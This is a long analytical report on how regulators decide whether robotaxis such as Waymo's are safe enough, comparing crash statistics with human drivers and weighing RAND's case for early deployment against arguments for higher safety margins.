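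Neither way of counting is satisfactory. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles equal about 20,000 years of driving by an average American, and anyone who drove that long would get many tickets. A points limit designed for individuals would therefore ban any large fleet, however well it drove. But treating the cars as separate drivers ignores the software they share. Unlike a human driver's mistake, one Waymo car's mistake gives good reason to expect the same mistake from others in the same situation, as happened on May 18, when seven cars drove between the cones.

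A trucking company is a better comparison than a single motorist. Federal regulators can order one to stop operating immediately, without waiting for a crash, if its practices make death or serious injury substantially more likely. The legal term for this is also "imminent hazard". So the authorities already treat some human drivers roughly as California treated Waymo, when their company's practices are the source of the danger.

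### The rule each authority applied

Neither Arizona nor California had published a crash rate at which it would withdraw permission. Their three decisions imply these rules:

| Choice | Arizona and Uber | California and Cruise | California and Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Outcome measure | One death | One injury, and what the car did after it | Entries into construction zones, and one attempt to pass police |
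| Margin | None | None | None |
| Standard of proof | The governor's judgment, 8 days after the crash | The department's finding, 22 days after the crash | The department's finding, 6 days after the first November incident |
| Withdrawal rule | Suspend all testing if a car kills someone and the company appears not to have put safety first | Suspend all driverless permits if the cars appear unsafe and the company withholds safety information | Bar the cars from one type of road if a dangerous fault recurs there after the company has tried to fix it |

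The standard of proof for withdrawing a car from the road is far lower than for showing statistically that it is safer than a human driver, which takes millions of miles. The lower standard can be defended. A crash rate is an average over many causes, so it takes a lot of driving to measure. A single crash with a full recording can reveal one cause in detail, and if that cause is in the software, every car running it has the same fault. From one fatal crash, the NTSB could tell that Uber's cars would fail to classify other jaywalkers as pedestrians.

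An authority may overreact to a single event, because one event can't show how often the fault will cause harm. Any fleet that drives hundreds of millions of miles will have rare faults, and some will survive the first attempt at a fix. If a regulator withdrew permission for each of these, even a fleet much safer than human drivers would spend a lot of time parked. California limited this disruption in 2026 by closing only the freeways. It could limit it further by publishing its conditions for reopening them, such as a number of supervised passes through construction zones without an entry.

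The rules also affect what companies report. Cruise lost its permits partly because it disclosed too little, which gives other companies a strong reason to be open. But Waymo described 13 entries and a software fix in a public filing, and those details made it easier to see the November incidents as a repeated fault. If companies expect a frank recall report to count against them later, they may write vaguer ones. A regulator can reduce that risk by penalizing concealment much more heavily than a fault the company has reported, as California did when it suspended Cruise's driverless service throughout the state and Waymo's only on freeways.

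## Waymo's crash record and how it is compared with human driving

California took Waymo's cars off its freeways without citing a crash rate, and nobody had published one for Waymo's freeway driving. But for surface streets, Waymo publishes its mileage, a list of its crashes and an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Waymo's latest figures, published in September 2026, show 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than average human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles. Those reductions equal 841 and 55 crashes. That implies about 183 injury crashes where humans would have had 1,024, and 3 serious crashes where humans would have had 58. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% rarer.

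Three is a small number to base a percentage on. By the usual 95% standard, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes over that distance. The true reduction in serious crashes could therefore be as low as 85% or as high as 99%, which makes the cars somewhere between 7 and 90 times as safe. The injury figure is much firmer, at roughly five to six and a half times as safe. (Both ranges treat the human benchmark as exact, which it isn't.)

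### How Waymo estimates the human rate

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and it avoids a national average because crash rates vary widely from place to place. Its benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

Waymo then counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, which nearly doubles the human rate. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The vehicle count is the fair one here because when a robotaxi hits a human-driven car, the robotaxi company records a whole crash against its own miles only, whereas the ordinary crash rate divides that crash by the miles of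 both cars.

The next step corrects for unreported crashes. According to a federal estimate, the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by counting every 68 recorded crashes as about 100. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national figure, and the true share may differ in Waymo's cities. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, because there is no good estimate of how many go unreported.

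Finally, Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, so their average is 3. If robotaxis do three-quarters of their driving downtown, they should be compared with humans who do the same, whose average would be 5.

Waymo's own crash counts come from the reports that federal rules require it to file for any crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment. Waymo includes those in which something touched its car, regardless of fault, and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved. It leaves out cars that were legally parked because police records don't count them as crashed vehicles. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report classifies it that way. If it can't get the report in time, it marks the case as "unknown",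 so the count of three serious crashes could still rise.

A count that leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo can miss bad crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes such a crash from October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not equipped to use. The Waymo stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV driver tried to go around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

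### The insurance institute's study

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It dealt with unreported crashes in the opposite way from Waymo. It left the human figures unadjusted and excluded robotaxi crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported.

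The researchers began with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering every company that ran highly automated cars. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these, which had happened off public roads or while a human was driving, or were not really crashes (such as a parking gate coming down on a car). For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, and counted both. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

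These judgments are subjective, but they can be checked against the federal reports, which mention police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of those the researchers threw out. The percentage falls from one group to the next, as it should if the judgments are sound. These percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 the researchers kept. If Waymo's share of the crashes grew in proportion, the company's advantage would fall only from 68% to about 64%.

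The 64 crashes happened over 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were in about 900,000 police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, which makes them 3.2 times as safe by this measure, with a 95% range of 2.5 to 4. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%. Seven of the Waymo crashes were of unknown severity, and counting all seven as injury crashes would lower that figure to about 72%.

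| Area | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result is based on too few miles to show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. Waymo had two crashes there in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. With one crash fewer, its rate would have been 48% below the human rate. The data are compatible with anything from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to almost four times as many. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

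### Why the two sets of figures differ

Waymo's 82% and the institute's 68% differ mostly because they cover different outcomes. The 82% covers injuries, while the 68% covers all crashes that someone might have reported to the police, including those that only damaged property. On injuries, the two sources almost agree, at 82% and 81%.

The two analyses reach similar results from very different crash rates. Waymo compares its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with 3.77 for humans, while Teoh and colleagues compare 0.28 with 1.49. Waymo's method counts more crashes than the institute's for both Waymo and human drivers, so the ratio hardly changes. Since the methods could easily have erred in different directions, their agreement is decent evidence that neither is badly wrong.

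Their human benchmarks can also be compared city by city, after removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes:

| Area | Waymo's human injury rate | The same without the correction | The institute's human injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark and the institute's are very close. In San Francisco, Waymo's is more than three times the institute's, probably because they cover different areas. Waymo drove mainly in the dense city itself and weighted its benchmark accordingly. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the surrounding towns, because official mileage was easier to get for it. They acknowledge the mismatch.

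The police records may also be less complete around San Francisco. More than half of the human crashes recorded there involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Drivers in California are unlikely to have so few minor crashes, so many of these probably never reached the records. Arizona also requires a report at $300 of damage, while California requires one at $1,000. Missing crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are. The institute's estimate of a 35% reduction for San Francisco is therefore probably too low, and its data show a reduction of about 75% for injury crashes in the same area.

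### Objections to the comparison

Both sources exclude freeways, though some critics suspect that the human figures include freeway miles, which Waymo's cars hardly drove until recently. Including those miles in the human figures would probably have made Waymo look worse, since drivers crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets. Because of the exclusion, a regulator can't use the published record to judge freeway safety. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, and says it will publish a separate comparison when it has driven enough miles.

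A better objection is that a human-driven car always has somebody in it who can get hurt, while a Waymo may be empty, as 31 of the 64 in the institute's study were. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, also raised this objection to Waymo's own figures.

The institute's data allow a rough estimate of how much the empty cars matter. Of the 33 crashes with somebody in the Waymo, 15 caused an injury or had an unknown outcome. Of the 31 with an empty Waymo, 6 did. If the empty cars' crashes had led to injuries or unknown outcomes as often as the others, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and Waymo's advantage on this measure would have been 66% instead of 75%. So empty cars explain some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it. Waymo makes a similar point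 using crashes that set off airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Those crashes show the same 82% reduction.

Empty trips also add traffic. But a car with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than a human driver would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile it replaced to cause as many injury crashes. Waymo miscalculates this threshold and understates its own case when it says that its cars would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. If half the car's miles were empty, it would drive two miles for each mile with a passenger and still have 64% fewer injury crashes than a human driver who made no empty trips.

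Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so a record built up over years may not describe the cars on the road today. Waymo answers that recent miles dominate the total, and it did drive about 100 million of the 271 million miles in the first half of 2026. The reported reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% at the end of 2025 to 94% in March, according to Waymo (2026), and then to 95% in June. But those percentages are about what would result if the number of serious crashes had stayed at three while the mileage grew. Even at its earlier crash rate, Waymo would have had about a 17% chance of driving 100 million miles without a serious crash, so this is only weak evidence that the cars are getting safer.

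Because the crash record is long, a regulator who relied on it would also notice a bad update very late. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes for the latest 10 million miles, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. Waymo says it uses separate tests, rather than the crash record, to judge each new version before release.

Waymo employees wrote the company's analysis and many of the journal articles behind it, but outsiders can download the crash list and match it to federal reports, and hiding an injury crash would break federal rules. The institute made its own judgments in its study, but it used Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions. False mileage could explain the whole 68% difference only if the cars had driven less than a third of the distance Waymo reported.

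Insurance claims are harder for a company to influence, because the people who were hurt file them. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers.

Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, makes a different complaint in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). He says crash counts leave out cars that cause problems without hitting anything, such as the dozens of Waymos that clogged San Francisco's streets on the Fourth of July. He is right, and a regulator who cares about blocked streets needs another outcome measure.

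### All drivers or careful ones

Both sources compare Waymo with all drivers on the road, including bad ones. Teoh and colleagues say this shows how the cars compare with the way people actually drive, not with how well a human could drive. They consider both comparisons legitimate.

Waymo uses a model of a better driver, called "NIEON" ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), to test how its software handles dangerous situations. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road. The Swiss Re study provides the closest real-world comparison with a higher standard, because it compares Waymo with recent car models, which have better safety equipment. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars.

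A rough comparison is possible without the missing mileage. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 1,024 injury crashes, including 641 in which vehicles collided at intersections, from behind or side by side. Usually only one of the two drivers made the mistake, so a driver who never made one, but was only average at avoiding other people's, would still be in about half of these crashes, or 320. Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes of all kinds. An alert human would also avoid some of the crashes other drivers cause, though nobody has measured how many. Still, Waymo's cars seem both to make few mistakes and to avoid many of other people's. At intersections they had 15 injury crashes, compared with an estimated 404 for average drivers.

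A careful human would struggle to avoid most of the crashes that remain. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a red light. The review found only one case in which a moving Waymo hit somebody and might have been partly responsible. The Waymo braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before it struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

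Waymo probably has a lower injury crash rate than a careful human driver, but the size of the gap is unknown and smaller than the gap between Waymo and the average driver. This applies only to the cities where Waymo has driven, none of which gets much snow.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

The formula used earlier for injury crashes also works for deaths. A fleet with a true rate of *r* deaths per mile has a chance of e^(−*rn*) of driving *n* miles without one, and that chance falls to 5% when *rn* reaches about 3. So if a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below

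3/*n*

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this to self-driving cars in the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as average. To show that it is five times as safe, it must drive five times as far, or about 1.4 billion miles.

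There is a catch in the larger number. A fleet that really was exactly five times as safe would have about three deaths in 1.4 billion miles, and would get through them without any only 5% of the time. Most fleets will have some deaths, and each one raises the distance required:

| Deaths so far | Miles to show it is as safe as average | Miles to show it is five times as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 1.4 billion |
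| 1 | 435 million | 2.2 billion |
| 2 | 578 million | 2.9 billion |
| 3 | 711 million | 3.6 billion |

### The deaths so far

Waymo's driverless cars have been in at least three fatal crashes. The website Humanoid Liability reports that in January 2025 a speeding Tesla hit a group of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. That September, in Tempe, Arizona, an empty Waymo turning right had given way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Boing Boing (2025) reports that another vehicle struck the motorcyclist less than a second later and drove off.

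The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. An SUV hit a man who was crossing the street and threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the Waymo had detected him stepping into the road and had already slowed from 24 mph to 5 mph. He hit its left rear side. The Waymo stopped and stayed where it was, unlike the Cruise car in a crash that began in much the same way. Police said nobody was at fault.

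There may be a fourth. In Phoenix on November 16, 2026, a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo, and one person went to hospital with life-threatening injuries. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* identifies that person as the speeding driver.

The San Francisco and Tempe crashes fall within the 271 million miles that Waymo has analysed. Their significance depends on whether a regulator counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo car or only the deaths the car causes.

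Human drivers in the institute's study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, they would have had six over Waymo's distance. Waymo had two, about two-thirds fewer. A fleet just as dangerous as the human drivers would have had two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 95% standard for statistical significance. The comparison also somewhat favors Waymo, because nearly half of its crashes in the study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and crashes on slow roads kill fewer people. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

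The national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is a reasonable benchmark for deaths caused, because it counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Nothing in the reports suggests that a Waymo caused either death. If Waymo caused none in 271 million miles, the upper bound on its rate is 1.1 per 100 million, almost exactly the national average. That is almost enough to show that Waymo's cars cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers do, although the national figure includes rural roads and freeways.

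Deaths have probably fallen by less than the 95% reduction in serious crashes. If they had also fallen by 95%, Waymo would be expected to have been in about 0.3 fatal crashes, with only a 4% chance of being in two or more. A smaller reduction isn't surprising, because even a robotaxi that avoids running people over can do little about a speeding car that hits it while it is stopped. In Waymo's own simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

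There is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than average drivers do on the same streets, and fairly good evidence that they are in fewer fatal crashes. People in surveys wanted cars to be four to five times as safe, measured by deaths, and nobody can yet show that Waymo's cars are five times as safe by that measure. With two fatal crashes on record, showing this would take 2.9 billion miles, according to the table. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo would need another 13 years to drive that far, or less if its fleet grows, and it would have to avoid any more fatal crashes in that time.

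### Tesla's robotaxis

Outsiders can't do most of these calculations for Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI, but that record means little without the mileage. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, where Tesla runs its service, average human drivers would drive 200,000 miles without an injury crash about half the time, and a million miles only 4% of the time.

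Tesla also redacts the descriptions in its federal crash reports, so researchers can't judge which crashes a human would have reported or who ran into whom. No one can tell from the public record whether Tesla's cars are safer than Waymo's or more dangerous than the average driver. No federal rule requires a robotaxi company to publish its mileage. Teoh and colleagues want a rule requiring every company to report its miles by month and location, and to separate miles driven with a human supervisor from miles driven without one.

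## RAND's case for early deployment and the arguments for a higher bar

If regulators had required proof that Waymo's cars are in a fifth as many fatal crashes as human drivers, they would still be delaying the cars' deployment. Waymo estimates that over the 271 million miles its cars have driven, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND built a model to estimate how many people die during such delays.

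### How the model works

In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves compared three rules for allowing automated cars on American roads. Regulators could let people buy the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, or wait until they were 75% or 90% safer (four or ten times as safe).

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list the inputs:

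- how fast total driving would grow without automated cars, and how much they add to it
- how much safer ordinary cars become
- when automated cars arrive and how widely they spread
- how safe they are at first and later
- whether owners can upgrade the ones already on the road

The model uses these inputs to estimate annual road deaths with and without automated cars. It does not predict the inputs, so it can only show what follows from a given set of assumptions.

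Kalra and Groves compared the rules under about 500 sets of conditions. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the 10% rule could save thousands more lives than the stricter rules over 15 years, and it did better under nearly all conditions. Over 30 years it saved more lives under all of them, in many cases more than half a million more.

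RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and do 80% of American driving after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers take to them faster, and they reach 80% of driving in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives. (RAND also discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a start-up developing automated vehicles, and says this had no influence on the research.)

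### Learning from deployment

Kalra and Groves assumed that automated cars improve through experience, so a large fleet on public roads would improve faster than a small test fleet. In AZPM's *Waiting for perfect self driving cars could cost lives*, Kalra attributes "a huge amount of savings" to this faster learning, on top of the lives saved by the initial 10% improvement in safety.

An example shows how much can depend on it. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, and automated cars take over half of the driving as soon as regulators allow them. Humans would have killed 20,000 people a year in that half, so cars that are 10% safer would save 2,000 lives a year and cars that are 90% safer would save 18,000. Suppose also that a company with only a test fleet needs 20 years to get from 10% safer to 90% safer, and that the improvement comes all at once at the end.

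If wide use cuts the time needed to make the cars 90% safer than human drivers from 20 years to ten, allowing them now saves 20,000 lives in the first decade and 360,000 in the next two. If wide use doesn't speed up improvement, allowing them now saves 40,000 lives over the first 20 years and 180,000 in the last ten. Waiting until the cars are 90% safer saves no lives for 20 years, then 180,000 in the last decade. The table also shows both early deployment cases for cars that turn out to be 10% more dangerous than humans at first.

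| First cars | Does wide use speed up improvement? | Lives saved in 30 years by admitting them now | Lives saved by waiting | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% safer | Yes | 380,000 | 180,000 | Costs 200,000 lives |
| 10% safer | No | 220,000 | 180,000 | Costs 40,000 lives |
| 10% more dangerous | Yes | 340,000 | 180,000 | Costs 160,000 lives |
| 10% more dangerous | No | 140,000 | 180,000 | Saves 40,000 lives |

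In the first row, four-fifths of the lives lost by waiting are lost because the cars improve more slowly. Faster improvement can even justify deploying cars that are worse than human drivers. Waiting saves lives only in the last row, where the first cars are worse than human drivers and deploying them doesn't make them improve sooner.

In RAND's two published scenarios, faster learning explains little of the difference in lives saved. The early cars become about 90% safer in 2035, only five years before the late ones go on sale at that level. Most of the 520,000 extra lives saved must come from earlier adoption, since by 2040 people in the early scenario have been buying the cars for 20 years. Starting early may matter less for robotaxis, because a company can probably expand its own fleet faster than private buyers replace their cars.

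Kalra and Groves did identify conditions in which waiting would turn out about as well as early deployment. The cars would have to improve quickly without widespread use, which seemed implausible to them in 2017. Waymo has since come close to meeting that condition. According to the insurance institute's figures, by the end of 2024 its driverless cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 50 million miles, a distance Americans drive in about eight minutes.

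This doesn't refute RAND's argument. Groves warned in Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017) that it might take very long for the cars to be many times better than humans "in all possible conditions", and Waymo's record covers surface streets in a few cities without much snow. But Waymo's cars drove those 50 million miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel, which suggests that cars can learn a great deal from small-scale deployment. That weakens the case for deploying them everywhere early.

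### A buffer against measurement error

These calculations assume that the level of safety at launch is known. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that the RAND study made the same assumption, whereas a regulator has to decide without knowing how safe the car is. A car that was 10% safer than average would have to drive roughly 22 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing that it was safer than average, with 95% confidence and from deaths alone. If the comparison uses injury crashes and Waymo's benchmark, the distance falls to about 65 million miles.

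In Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?*, the engineer Philip Koopman suggested that self-driving cars should be about ten times safer than the average human before regulators approve them. With that margin, a measurement error would be unlikely to hide a car that was worse than a human. Kalra answered that the delay would be deadly, citing the model's estimate that the 10% rule would save some 500,000 more lives between 2020 and 2050 than much higher standards would.

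The size of the buffer should depend on how wrong the measurement could be. If the benchmark overstates the human crash rate by a factor of two, a car that appears twice as safe as a human is only equally safe. Errors that large are realistic. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that death rates per mile in Pennsylvania differ about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road. Waymo's and the insurance institute's human benchmarks for San Francisco differ more than threefold.

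A regulator who had only a crude national average might therefore reasonably require a car to measure four or five times safer than human drivers. But comparing the car with human drivers on the same kinds of road removes much of the error, and doing so is a much smaller burden than keeping a safe car off the road. Koopman and Widen themselves say that a tenfold margin would make small errors harmless but may demand more safety than necessary.

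Comparing cars on the same roads doesn't correct for differences in their safety equipment. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than the average human-driven car, where automatic emergency braking accounts for the entire improvement. The driving software makes these cars more dangerous than they would be with a human at the wheel, but this doesn't show up in the comparison because many older cars lack the braking system. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". It would matter a lot for a car that was only 10% safer, but it can't explain much of Waymo's advantage. When Waymo and Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with recent models, Waymo's still had 90% fewer injury claims.

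### One fault in thousands of cars

A software update can make a whole fleet start making the same driving error overnight, which doesn't happen with human drivers. Koopman and Widen list other events that could affect hundreds of robotaxis at once, such as a power cut that disables traffic lights or an overloaded phone network. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) describes a milder case in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when the power failed and many Waymos froze in place, jamming major intersections.

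A good average record offers little protection against this. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes a week over a fleet's mileage, and the fleet is five times as safe, so it has 20 and prevents 80. One week a bad update makes the cars ten times as dangerous as human drivers. They have 1,000 injury crashes, 900 more than human drivers would have had, and the fleet needs about 11 normal weeks to prevent that many. A fleet ten times as safe as human drivers would still need ten weeks.

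Now suppose the company gives the update to a tenth of its cars first. Those cars have 90 more injury crashes than human drivers would, while the rest of the fleet prevents 72. The fleet makes up for the 18 additional crashes in less than two days of normal driving. In this example, releasing updates gradually, with a quick way to undo them, limits the harm far more than doubling the margin does.

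Koopman also told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" on their safety data after major updates. That would stop them from using an old record as evidence that new software is safe, but a company that updated often would never drive far enough to establish a new record. Gradual release at least exposes fewer people while companies gather evidence.

### Who bears the remaining harm

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman uses a hypothetical country to show that total harm can't be the only measure of safety. Automated cars have replaced all human drivers there and cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but each of the 10,000 is a child hit on a marked crossing in a school zone by a speeding car that ran a red light. Koopman stresses that nobody expects this to happen.

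Less extreme shifts in risk are plausible. Engineers often program a car to minimise risk calculated from the car's own point of view, and *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports that this may increase the risk to other road users. A car that stops when it can't handle a situation may protect its passenger but block an ambulance. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, cite 74 reports by San Francisco's fire department of robotaxis interfering with its work. Eleven came from around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls.

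A large enough safety margin does protect groups that suffer a large share of deaths. Pedestrians were 7,522 of the roughly 40,000 people killed on American roads in 2022, or about 19%. If automated cars replaced all human drivers, drove the same distance and were more than 5.3 times as safe, they would kill fewer than 7,522 people, so pedestrian deaths would fall even if every victim were a pedestrian. In general, if a group suffers a share *s* of today's deaths, a margin above 1/*s* guarantees that its deaths won't rise. For a group with 1% of the deaths, say road workers, the guarantee requires a margin of 100, which is a very demanding standard.

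A simpler requirement is that no group ends up worse off. In June 2026 Families for Safe Streets, an organisation founded by people whose relatives had been killed or badly injured in crashes, proposed a "Gain and Guard" rule in *Safety First, Always*. Automated cars would have to reduce the rates of deaths, injuries and crashes at least tenfold on average before full commercial use (the gain). They also must not increase those rates in any single operating environment, such as a type of road or weather (the guard).

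It is hard to measure whether a system meets the "never worse" guard. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the framework, warns that in a small enough area a regulator can't tell a dangerous system from an unlucky one. This has already happened in Austin, where Waymo had 4% more crashes per mile than human drivers in the insurance institute's data. Under a literal reading of "never worse", the whole fleet would have failed because of two crashes. *Ten Times Safer* suggests setting minimum sample sizes in advance and judging small areas by events common enough to count, such as injuries, insurance claims and traffic violations.

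People who care only about the number of deaths will object that protecting every group may save fewer lives overall. Koopman accepts this, and would start by saving "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" if that meant meeting the other requirements. In the school-zone example, banning the cars until the fault was fixed would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. But a regulator could ban them only from school zones, which would keep most of the benefit and prevent the children's deaths.

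### People who did not agree to the risk

Cyclists have no say in whether a robotaxi drives beside them, whereas its passengers choose to get in. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier describes two medical comparisons that support opposite conclusions. A neurosurgeon argued in the New York Times that doctors end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and that driverless cars deserve the same urgency. A co-author of a forthcoming book on automated driving argued that regulators would surely have halted a drug trial with so many deaths.

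The second comparison gets drug trials wrong, because the relevant question in a trial is whether more people die with the drug than without it. But people crossing the street, unlike patients in a trial, have not agreed to take part.

Cyclists haven't consented to the risk from human drivers either. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) notes that people widely assume ordinary driving is a permissible way to put others at risk, although philosophers have seldom examined that assumption. If people do assume this and the assumption is sound, replacing a human driver with a safer machine reduces a risk the cyclist already bore without consent. It would be odd for the cyclist to object to the machine, but not the human driver, for lack of consent.

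Consent matters much more when the cars are worse than humans. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility of allowing cars that are not quite as safe as human drivers. Project Syndicate's *Self-Driving Cars and AI Ethics* presents the argument that using such cars now could save many more lives later. In the third row of the table, which shows how this could happen, about 20,000 extra people die in the first decade, and better cars then save 360,000.

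Those 20,000 people would die for the benefit of others, without their consent and based on a forecast. Koopman and Widen call this a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones, and add that the promised benefits should count for less because they may never arrive. *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017) argues that selling driverless cars is unethical until they are safer than human drivers, and that after that the moral case turns against human driving. Consent is therefore a good argument for requiring at least equal safety, but a weak one for requiring five or ten times as much.

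### Harm that is cheap to avoid

A self-driving car can be safer than a human driver and still kill people whom a cheap repair would have saved. RAND acknowledged in 2016 that a rule of "at least as good" might encourage manufacturers to make cars only as safe as the rule required. Marco Conner of Families for Safe Streets goes further in Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026). Conner compares the human benchmark to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no belt, and wants the minimum to rise eventually from ten times safer than humans to a hundred times.

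Once a company has met a fixed margin, the rule gives it no reason to make its cars safer. If the rule requires cars to be ten times as safe as human drivers, a company whose cars are 11 times as safe has no reason under the rule to make a $50 repair. Another company might be unable to reach ten at any reasonable cost, even though its cars would prevent most crashes. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) points out that developers can reduce the risk of automated driving but never eliminate it if the cars are used at all, and that regulations assuming otherwise might keep the technology off the road completely.

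A duty to fix faults fits the problem better, because it can depend on what the fix would cost. Courts can impose this duty through liability for negligence. According to the Cato Institute, carmakers would then take the right amount of care if they responded rationally to the law and courts weighed costs and benefits accurately. But judges in the experiment awarded 29% more for the same injury when a machine caused it, which gives some reason to doubt that courts would be accurate.

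Regulators can also order recalls, but only for an identifiable defect. Koopman imagines a city full of automated cars that drive like an average 18-year-old but have no specific defect a regulator could point to. The city's roads could be much more dangerous than they are now, so a minimum level of safety is needed as well as a duty to fix known faults.

### Early deaths and public backlash

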